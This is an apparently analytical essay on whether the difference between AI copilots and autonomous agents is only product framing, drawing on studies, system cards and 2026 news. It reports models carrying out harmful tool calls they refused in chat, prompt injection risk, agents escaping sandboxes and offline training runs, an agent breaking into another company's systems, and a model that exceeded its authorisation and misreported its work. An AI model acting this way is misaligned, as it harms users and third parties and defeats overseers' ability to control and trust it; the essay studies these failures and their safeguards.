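The notation used so far, y(w, p), leaves out the person. Adding her as h gives y(w, p, h), where h can also be "nobody". A study can then estimate one of two differences:

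- the product effect, y(w, agent, h) − y(w, copilot, h), with the same model and person
- the person effect, y(w, agent, h) − y(w, agent, nobody), with the same model and product.

| Study | What changed | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Product, and for some participants the model | Product effect, mixed with a model effect of unknown size |
| METR's developer trial | Whether the developer could use AI | Effect of AI tools as a whole |
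| METR's agent alone | Nothing | Performance without a person |
| τ²-Bench | Who controls the tools, and what the agent knows at the start | Cost of working through a simulated user |
| *ProSoftArena* | Whether a person could take over | Person effect |
| Cursor's default | Default mode, and anything else Cursor changed at the time | Effect on a whole organisation |

Subtracting the result of one of METR's two studies from the other doesn't give the person effect, because one study measured time and the other measured code quality. Their tasks also overlapped only in part, and the developers used a different harness from the agent.

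In Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants with more programming experience also seemed to gain more from the agent. Any single figure for the gap between a copilot and an agent therefore depends on who was tested as well as on the two products. This is consistent with the configuration claim, since a user's skill is outside the weights, but it means that copying a vendor's settings won't necessarily reproduce the vendor's results.

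A better experiment would combine parts of these designs by randomly assigning people to use the same model, at the same reasoning effort, in either a chat panel or an agent. Researchers would also run the agent alone on the same tasks. METR lists experiments with fixed tasks among its options for future work, though it would use them to compare AI with no AI. The main obstacle is the cost of recruiting enough people. If a copilot led to correct solutions 25 percent of the time and an agent 40 percent, researchers would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, whereas Chen and colleagues had 20 people in total.

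## Whether safe behaviour carries over from chat to agent

Moving a model from chat to an agent lets it finish more work, but can also let it do more harm. Suppose the developer asks how to free some disk space, and the model wrongly takes a folder of old invoices for a duplicate. In a chat panel, the model tells her to delete the folder. The shop loses nothing unless she believes it and types the command, and she may remember what the folder is for. As an agent, the model makes a tool call to delete the folder itself. If the permission mode allows the call, the folder is deleted before she knows there was anything to check.

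An agent also reads web pages, documentation and bug reports that strangers wrote and nobody has checked, any of which could contain a prompt injection. A chat model without tools receives only what the developer and the vendor give it. A chat assistant that searches the web has some of the same exposure as an agent, but it has fewer ways to act on a planted instruction.

The length of a run matters too. If each action has a small chance ε of being a serious mistake, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in n actions is

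1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a thousand, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.2 percent for two chat replies, about 4 percent for the earlier 40-action clean-up, and 63 percent for a run of 1,000 actions. Real mistakes aren't independent, because an agent that runs the tests may catch an early error, while one that doesn't may build the rest of its work on it.

A model may behave less carefully when it has tools. The discussion so far has assumed that the model is equally careful in both products and that only the consequences differ.

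### Refusals with and without tools

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and tests of that training mostly cover what the model writes. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues that compared GPT-4o in chat with GPT-4o as an agent operating a web browser. Harmful requests succeeded 12 percent of the time in chat and 74 percent of the time in the browser, without any special wording. The survey also covers a study by Chiang and colleagues in which a web agent failed to refuse 46.6 percent of malicious tasks, although the underlying model refused all of them without the agent software.

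GPT-4o is now old, and a browser agent differs from a chat window in its instructions and inputs as well as its tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) come closer to changing only the tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched groups of three. The first version of each request is plain chat, the second offers the model tools, such as one for placing trades or one for changing a student's grade, and the third adds pressure to comply. The test harness has no planning or memory. Twenty fixed rules determine whether a tool call is unsafe, for example because it requests protected data.

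The paper's main measure is how many of the harmful requests a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in a separate run with tools. Under ordinary prompting, between 10 and 52 percent did.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all harmful requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat | Unsafe call, requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
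| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. If a model refuses a share r of requests in chat, and makes unsafe calls on a share u of all requests and a share d of those it refused, then it makes unsafe calls on a share (u − rd)/(1 − r) of those it did not refuse.

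Refusals carried over partly in all five models. The fourth column would contain only zeros if they had carried over completely, and would match the fifth if they hadn't carried over at all. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call when it had refused the request in chat, while for Qwen the refusal made little difference.

A model can have a low rate of unsafe calls without being careful. Command R called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama, so it looks safe largely because it seldom uses tools. A model that makes no unsafe call also hasn't necessarily refused the request, since it may have given a harmful answer in text.

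The matched prompts also differ in wording. Only the versions with tools mention them, which could account for part of the gap. False alarms probably explain little of the gap, because the rules flagged only 1.4 to 3.4 percent of harmless runs.

The gap varied greatly with the instructions. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders to otherwise neutral instructions, the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls fell from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma and from 37 to 11 percent for Llama. Gemma's 3 percent is about the rate of false alarms, so it is the closest these results come to no gap. Instructions that encouraged tool use raised Mistral's share from 25 to 49 percent.

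These instructions are part of the harness, so a vendor can narrow the gap without retraining the model, as the configuration claim would suggest. But with the same reminders, Qwen still made unsafe calls on 39 percent of the requests it had refused in chat. Since the gap ranges from 3 to 39 percent across models under one harness, it must depend heavily on the weights. This counts against the configuration claim, although all five models are open and much weaker than those in Copilot or Codex.

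#### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can refuse a harmful request in its text and still carry it out in the same reply. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6 percent of the models' harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. Someone who read only the text would think the model had declined. The paper used open models, but it cites an earlier finding by Cartagena and Teixeira of the same split between words and actions in frontier models.

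*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that when tools are involved, models still carry much of the information that a request is harmful, but a different threshold determines whether they refuse. Much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to act. If that holds for commercial models, a model in a chat panel with a search tool could refuse less reliably than one without, even when the tool goes unused.

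Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. Earlier research had found a pattern in a chat model's internal activity that accompanies refusal. In four of their five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. Its strength also predicted unsafe calls fairly well. In a randomly chosen pair of one unsafe and one safe run, the pattern was weaker in the unsafe run 76 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the model. But restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in most models, so its weakening is only part of the explanation. When restoring it did prevent an unsafe call, the model usually made no call at all.

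A small training experiment in *Before Retrieval Begins* is the closest thing to a counterexample. It fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none of which contained a tool call. In some models, this reduced harmful tool calls on new requests without reducing harmless ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, it also cut harmless calls, to 80.7 percent. The experiment was a pilot with a single run per model, but it suggests that refusals learned in text can carry over to actions, depending on the model.

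### Protections in the weights and in the product

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex divide their safeguards into those in the model and those in the product.

| Risk | In the weights | In the product |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for malicious software | Training to refuse; GPT-5-Codex scored 100% on OpenAI's test set | Extra monitoring for possible harm |
| Prompt injection | Training to ignore planted instructions; GPT-5-Codex ignored 98% in tests | Network access off by default; users choose which sites to allow |
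| Lost or damaged files | GPT-5.2-Codex's training to leave a user's own edits alone | Edits only inside the project; in the cloud, a computer separate from the user's |

OpenAI says that the refusals it had taught for ChatGPT already carried over to related coding tasks, such as a request to build a website for selling illegal drugs. Requests involving malicious software needed more training. For codex-1, the company generated artificial examples that combined prompts, code and computing environments, and used them to teach the model which requests to refuse and which defensive work to help with.

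The prompt injection figure shows why OpenAI doesn't rely on training alone. If a model ignores 98 percent of attacks and each attack is independent, an agent that meets 35 of them has about an even chance of obeying at least one. With network access off, an agent that obeys an attack still has trouble sending the developer's code to anyone. If the developer turns network access on, perhaps to install a new package, safety depends more on how well training taught the model to resist attacks.

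When another company runs an OpenAI model in its own agent, the model keeps the refusals trained into its weights. Codex's sandbox is separate from the model, so the company has to build its own limits, which may differ in quality.

Training for agent work doesn't seem to have damaged the model's refusals in chat. On difficult conversations in 11 categories of forbidden content, GPT-5-Codex scored higher than GPT-5's reasoning version in seven categories and at most 3.6 points lower in the rest. Three months later, OpenAI said it didn't believe such conversational tests reflected the real-world risk of GPT-5.2-Codex. It therefore accepted a lower score than the previous model's on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around refusals). Chat scores still matter where a Codex model also answers plain questions, as on GitHub.

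A refusal test also can't detect some of the most ordinary risks. OpenAI gives the example of "clean the folder", an instruction that can lead an agent to delete work that isn't saved elsewhere. The request is harmless and the model should accept it, so the danger lies only in how the model carries it out.

### OpenAI's restrictions in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model got around restrictions on its environment while pursuing tasks they had given it. Earlier models would usually have stopped at such a restriction and returned to the user. OpenAI paused access to the model.

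The persistence that caused the problem also made the model useful, since the model had recently disproved a long-standing mathematical conjecture. But this persistence exposed a weakness in approval systems that judge one action at a time. In the earlier notation, unless the situation s includes the whole history, the rule P(a, s) may allow every action in a sequence whose result nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it and alert the user.

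OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to do this better. It turned the failures into new tests. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. The post gives no rates, and OpenAI graded its own system, so it is hard to know how large the improvement was.

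The same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some inference (running a model rather than training it). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the pause covered OpenAI's most advanced models in research clusters, for jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. OpenAI also required close monitoring when models at least as capable as Sol were trained or evaluated with tools, and later extended this to all of Astra's inference with tools. It estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed for that inference by 20 percent.

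#### The September pause

On September 20, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It also paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the company's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

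In that wording, "with tool-use" may apply to all three activities or only to inference. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) interpreted the pause as applying to training with tools, and noted that OpenAI hadn't specified the other models or the restriction's scope. On either reading, the pause on inference didn't cover a model that only produced text for a person to read.

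OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), published three weeks later. The company had first used teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Internal inference resumed the same day as training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Neither report gives a date for resuming evaluation, but by November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described testing in sandboxes as part of the company's current research. OpenAI had also decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident.

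Training has resumed with agents that still have browsers and tools for running code, but they use a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI intends to keep this restriction until better safeguards justify more access. Separately, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

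OpenAI defined the pause on inference in terms of tool use, which treated the risk as dependent on what a model can reach. The same weights could be too dangerous to run with tools but acceptable to run without them. This rule makes sense only if copilot and agent differ in more than name. But it covered only the most capable models, so capability also mattered. The rule also doesn't cleanly separate the two products, because a chat assistant that searches the web uses a tool and, under a broad definition, would be treated the same as a background agent.

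The pause is evidence of how OpenAI judged the risk, but it doesn't measure the risk itself. The company may have chosen to pause tool use partly because it had just lost control of a tool and because tools are quick to switch off.

One detail of the September report complicates the idea that better training would have been enough. OpenAI said that its reward signal already penalised the agent's behaviour. Reinforcement learning can penalise an action only after the model has tried it, so the sandbox has to hold in the meantime. This fits the division of labour in *Managing frontier AI risk*, where OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and gives more weight to the model's own alignment once it has broader access. (Alignment is the degree to which a model acts as people intend.)

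### A model held back for its behaviour

In late September, after internal tests, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra it had planned for both ChatGPT and Codex. The decision focused on the model itself more than on either product. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it also misreported what it had done, and it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

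This decision was separate from the September pause, because the model in the training incident wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra (Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). But the trade-off resembles the one in July. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

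If a model exceeds its authority, a company could restrict its permissions and perhaps sell it only as a chat assistant. False reports are harder to contain this way, because they also weaken the developer's review of a background agent's work. The harness can log every tool call, but the developer would have to read the log, which uses up some of the time the agent saved her. In a chat panel without tools, the model takes no actions that it could misreport, though it can still give her a false answer.

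OpenAI chose to change the model's weights. It will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate what caused the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The news reports don't include test scores, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the model was or whether tighter settings would have been enough.

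Outside tests also suggest that such tendencies vary between models. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the version of GPT-6 Astra already on sale was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Part of the difference may come from ability, because a weaker model can attempt an attack and fail to complete it.

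## Arguments for and against calling the difference product framing

The argument for calling the line between assistive and autonomous AI product framing runs as follows:

1. The same weights serve the copilot and the agent.
2. The products' makers and users choose everything else that differs between them.
3. Whatever a maker or user chooses in this way is framing.
4. So the line between copilot and agent is framing.

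When a developer selects the same model in Copilot's chat panel and in the cloud agent, the same weights serve both products. Autocomplete uses different weights, and the weights may also differ when Auto picks the model. The product-framing argument therefore applies to fewer products than it seems to, though it does cover the ones people argue about most.

Makers and users also choose the tools, the permissions and the sandbox, but they don't choose all of their effects. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, for example, Qwen often refused a harmful request in chat but carried it out when it had tools.

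The argument wrongly infers that a difference is framing because the company chose it. If GitHub renamed its cloud agent "Copilot Helper" and changed nothing else, the developer could still assign the discount bug, go to lunch and come back to a pull request that corrects both files. If GitHub instead kept the name but removed the tool that runs the tests, the agent might correct `discounts.py` and break the invoice test without detecting the failure. GitHub would have chosen both changes, but only the new name is framing, because removing the test tool changes what the agent can do.

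A developer's choice isn't enough to make a difference product framing. OpenAI chose how to train GPT-5-Codex, so if choice were enough, the difference between two sets of weights would be framing too.

A defender could reply that "framing" means everything outside the weights. The premise is then true by definition, but the conclusion only restates the configuration claim. The argument seems persuasive because readers can easily accept the premise in this broad sense and then read "framing" narrowly in the conclusion, as if only names and presentation differed.

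### Autonomy as a design decision

A better defence of the configuration claim comes from Feng and colleagues, who argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has more autonomy and less agency than one that has many tools but keeps consulting its user. On this view, a company that turns a chat panel into a background agent makes two changes by adding tools and removing the person from most decisions.

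*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that a system can gain autonomy only if people direct or oversee it less. How closely people oversee a model is a fact about its deployment that nobody could find by inspecting the weights.

Some researchers link autonomy to capability. *Defining AI Agents* describes a 2023 framework by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI grows more capable. Feng and colleagues' proposals also give the model a larger role than their main argument suggests. The group wants an outside body to issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them. A certificate for Opus 5 in one harness wouldn't cover GPT-6 Astra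 in the same harness.

The test Feng and colleagues propose for assigning a level depends on the model even more. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user. If it reaches the required success rate, it gets level 5, the highest. If it doesn't, a user gives approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes, and the more help it needs, the lower its level. Suppose the required rate is 80 percent and two models run in the same harness with the same settings. One scores 85 percent alone and gets level 5. The other scores 60 percent alone and 82 percent with a user's advice, so it gets level 3. Only the weights differ, so the test partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from the level.

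Those who call the difference product framing could reply that the developer can still hold the stronger model at level 3 by making it consult the user. Capability would then limit how much autonomy makes sense, while the developer would decide how much to allow. *Separating Capability from Permission* takes this approach, listing the highest level of autonomy allowed at each level of capability. The position is sensible, but it means accepting that the difference between a good agent and a bad one depends partly on the weights.

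### Whether the model or the product is the agent

Some of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making several choices, which it calls a reference frame. The paper starts from a common definition of an agent: it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to what it observes. In its view, whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a choice by the observer. For the boundary, it uses Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.

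If we count only the weights, the chat panel and the background agent contain the same system, which takes in text and produces text. If we include the harness, they are different systems, because only the agent can edit files. People who disagree about whether they are the same AI may both be right, since they may be talking about different systems. Whether either product adapts also depends on the definition. The weights stay fixed while it runs, but a model that reads a test error and tries a different edit has adapted in one sense.

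This argument doesn't support the label claim, even though "frame" and "framing" sound alike. Once two people agree on a boundary, whether the system can delete a folder has only one correct answer. Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without a formal definition or proof, and leave open how to choose a frame. They mention the option of choosing whichever frame is most useful for explaining or predicting the system. By that standard, a developer worried about her files should include the harness. A company deciding whether to give a new model tools should look at the weights, because it needs to predict what the model will try to do with those tools.

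### Goals learned in training

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that common training methods can produce agency, which they define as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. Reinforcement learning directly trains a model to seek goals, and a model that learns to imitate human text may also pick up human goals, including self-preservation. If they are right, such a model in a chat panel is still an agent but has few ways to act.

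Scientist AI is a proposed alternative kind of system that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Its training objective wouldn't depend on its effects on the world, so training wouldn't reward it for influencing events. A forecast can still affect what it predicts, such as an election, so the system could predict what would happen if it didn't exist.

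Scientist AI could also check the actions of ordinary agents. In the earlier notation, it would allow an action a in situation s only if

Pr(harm | a, s) < τ,

where τ is the highest risk that people are willing to accept. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar structure, but its classifier is an ordinary Claude model. Bengio and colleagues want the reviewer to be a system with no goals of its own.

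*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of advanced AI, likewise argues that models behave more like agents as companies train them to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests. The breakout required both a persistent model and an environment with a way out, so it doesn't separate the effects of training and configuration. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 is better evidence for the role of training, because earlier models would usually have stopped at the restrictions that the new model got around.

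Defenders of the configuration claim can answer that a model with goals does no harm without a way to act. Bengio and colleagues partly agree, since they list narrowing an AI's actions and shortening its plans among the ways to reduce risk. But they also worry about persuasion, and a persuasive model could act through its user. In a chat panel, the developer runs the commands, so the safeguard is her judgement, which works well for a one-line correction but less well for a long script she doesn't understand.

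Scientist AI is a research plan mainly concerned with systems at or above human ability. It suggests that training could make a system non-agentic, which would be a stronger guarantee than a permission mode can give. The paper doesn't show that today's copilots have goals.

### Tool AI and the pressure to automate

*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* traces this debate to 2012, before large language models, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised an AI safety organisation for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps, which finds and displays a good route but leaves the user to decide whether to take it.

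Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would best achieve some result. A tool then explains that action to the user, while an agent carries it out. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from what follows it in nearly all modern software, so they could run the same program either way. He expected even very advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and to be far safer that way.

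Karnofsky's view is close to the configuration claim, in which the model works out what to do and the harness either shows the answer or acts on it. But he assumed that the calculation would involve no motives, and modern training makes this less certain. The weights that answer a chat question may come from reinforcement learning on whole agent tasks, which trains the model to plan and act together even if the product later separates the two steps.

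Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the organisation Karnofsky had criticised, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that a tool and an agent would be much more alike in their internal workings than in their outward behaviour, so building either one safely would require solving many of the same problems. He also thought it would be harder than it sounded for an AI to explain its recommendations. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check the claim and have to trust it. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a developer pastes in code she can't follow.

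Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents even if tools are possible, partly for economic reasons. If a person's work takes a share h of the total time, making everything else instant speeds up the job by at most a factor of 1/h. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants who used OpenHands were active for 12.5 of the 27.9 minutes on successful tasks, so h was about 0.45. With an infinitely fast agent, they would have finished those tasks only 2.2 times as fast. Any further speedup would require reducing the person's part.

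Gwern's other reason is that acting makes an AI better at answering questions. In the discount example, the agent found the second mistake by opening a file that the chat model couldn't read. An agent can also choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

The market has mostly moved as Gwern predicted, from autocomplete to background agents in about four years. But vendors still sell copilots, and Gwern acknowledges that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the spread of agents. OpenAI's pause on tool use shows that such fears can affect a company's decisions. Karnofsky could also answer that a product can be safer even if it sells less.

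Neither side of the debate over tool and agent AIs supports the claim that the difference is only product framing. Karnofsky thought the difference mattered for safety, and Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete tools makes sense only if agents can do something that tools can't.

### When one setting turns a copilot into an agent

A developer can switch from asking questions to agent mode in the same chat panel. A distinction that can be removed with one click may seem to protect nobody. Feng and colleagues make a similar point against AI companies' safety frameworks, many of which judge risk by whether a system can complete certain tasks on its own. Such a framework might rate an agent that earns money alone as more dangerous than one that needs a user's approval first, even though the risks are about the same if the user only has to give a simple approval.

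How much a limit protects people depends on who can remove it and how hard that is.

| Limit | Who can remove it | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default setting | The user, often with one click | Accidents among people who keep the default | Deliberate use of the other setting |
| Setting fixed by an administrator | The administrator | Risky shortcuts by employees | The administrator's own mistakes; use of a personal account |
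| Ability absent from the weights | Someone who can retrain the model | Use of that ability in any harness | Retraining; abilities that testers missed |

Defaults can matter a great deal, as when most Claude Code users kept the lower default reasoning effort. But many users turned off some permission prompts, and people seem more likely to change a default that keeps interrupting them. The vendor can also change a default, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default, so users can lose the protection of permission prompts without changing a setting themselves.

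Defaults do little to protect people other than the user. Customers whose addresses are in the shop's database have no say in which permission mode a developer picks. An administrator who blocks agents from that database protects the customers even when the developer is in a hurry. But the block has to cover every route to the data, or the developer could get around it by connecting another company's agent.

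Leaving an ability out of a model's weights is the most secure way to limit it, and the hardest to arrange. In 2023, AutoGPT's users could allow every action and still not get a reliable agent, because the models weren't good enough. A vendor that deliberately removed such skills would lose them in every product that uses those weights. The copilot would probably get worse too, since finding a bug takes similar skills whether a person or the model edits the file. OpenAI has merged Codex into its general model line, so it would need separate models again to remove agent skills from chat alone. If the weights are public, other people can train a missing skill back in. Testers can also wrongly conclude that a model lacks a skill when a poor harness is hiding it.

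Because switching is easy, a copilot is a poor safeguard against a user who wants an agent, but that doesn't make the two settings equally dangerous. If the model mistakes a folder of old invoices for a duplicate, a developer who stayed in ask mode won't lose the folder, as she might with an agent.

### Scoring a person and a model together

The same distinction affects what companies learn from benchmarks. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI solve a task together. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's web page, expresses the result for model i as

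Y = fᵢ(K, L).

Here K is the token or compute budget, L is minutes of human time, and Y is how well the pair performs. A complete evaluation would report results for the model alone, fᵢ(K, 0), the person alone, fᵢ(0, L), and the two together. Most benchmarks report only the model alone.

Suppose a person working alone scores 50, and two models give these results:

| | Alone | With 30 minutes of a person's time |
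|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 74 |
| Model B | 62 | 85 |

A benchmark that scores models working alone can rank one model above another that is much more useful to the person. It rewards skill at assisting people only when the same skill, such as writing correct code, also helps the model when it works alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Bansal and colleagues in which making a model more accurate could make the human-AI team less effective, because people found the model harder to predict.

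To raise A's score of 74, a company could improve the product, for example by showing each edit next to the test it affects. It could also change the weights by training the model to ask better questions, as collaboration training does, or do both. The score alone wouldn't show which change had helped. But a centaur evaluation has to specify the interface, so researchers can hold it fixed to compare models, or hold the model fixed to compare interfaces. A ranking of complete products would again mix the effects of the model and the interface.

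The Stanford group is still preparing its own evaluations, but other researchers have run similar ones. In *CentaurEval*, 45 participants each did two programming tasks alone and two with Copilot. They solved 18.9 percent of the tasks alone and 31.1 percent with Copilot. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone in Copilot's agent mode, solved 0.67 percent. Participants with Copilot used more than four times as many tokens per task as the model alone (2.2 million versus 0.5 million), so K wasn't equal. But giving Sonnet ten attempts at each task raised its success rate only to 3.1 percent, so the extra computing probably explains little of the gap.

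The model's score was low by design, because the researchers kept only kinds of task that a baseline model solved at most 5 percent of the time. The experiment shows that on some tasks a person and an agent can do better together than either does alone, but it doesn't show how common such tasks are. The models date from July 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may solve many of the tasks unaided.

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models do work with how well they help with it. On seven realistic work tasks, each model either produced the result itself or wrote advice for a weaker model that produced it. The best model at doing the work lost its lead as an adviser on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did better without advice than with advice from any of the other models, and only one model's advice helped on average.

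These results count against the configuration claim. If moving from doing to advising lowered every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. Because the ranking changed, the size of the gap seems to depend on the weights. But the worker was a model rather than a person, and other models judged the results. A skilled developer might ignore bad advice that a weak model would follow, so advisers could rank differently with people.

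Testing with people is slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest using solo benchmarks for basic screening, simulated users during development and real people for systems close to release. They want to keep solo tests, which a self-driving car clearly needs. They also point out that some safety tests already measure a person and an AI together, such as tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

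A high team score doesn't prove that the model assisted anyone, because if a model scores 95 alone, the pair can score 95 while the person does nothing. Rewarding the improvement from human involvement, fᵢ(K, L) − fᵢ(K, 0), would create a worse incentive, because a company could raise that difference by making the model less able to work alone. *CentaurEval* avoids the problem by excluding tasks that models can already do, but acknowledges that the remaining tasks may become solvable without human help as models improve. Kulveit and colleagues would also measure what happens to the person, including how much she learns, whether she relies on the AI only when she should, and how much control she feels she has. Those measures could still distinguish a good copilot from a good agent when both finish the job.
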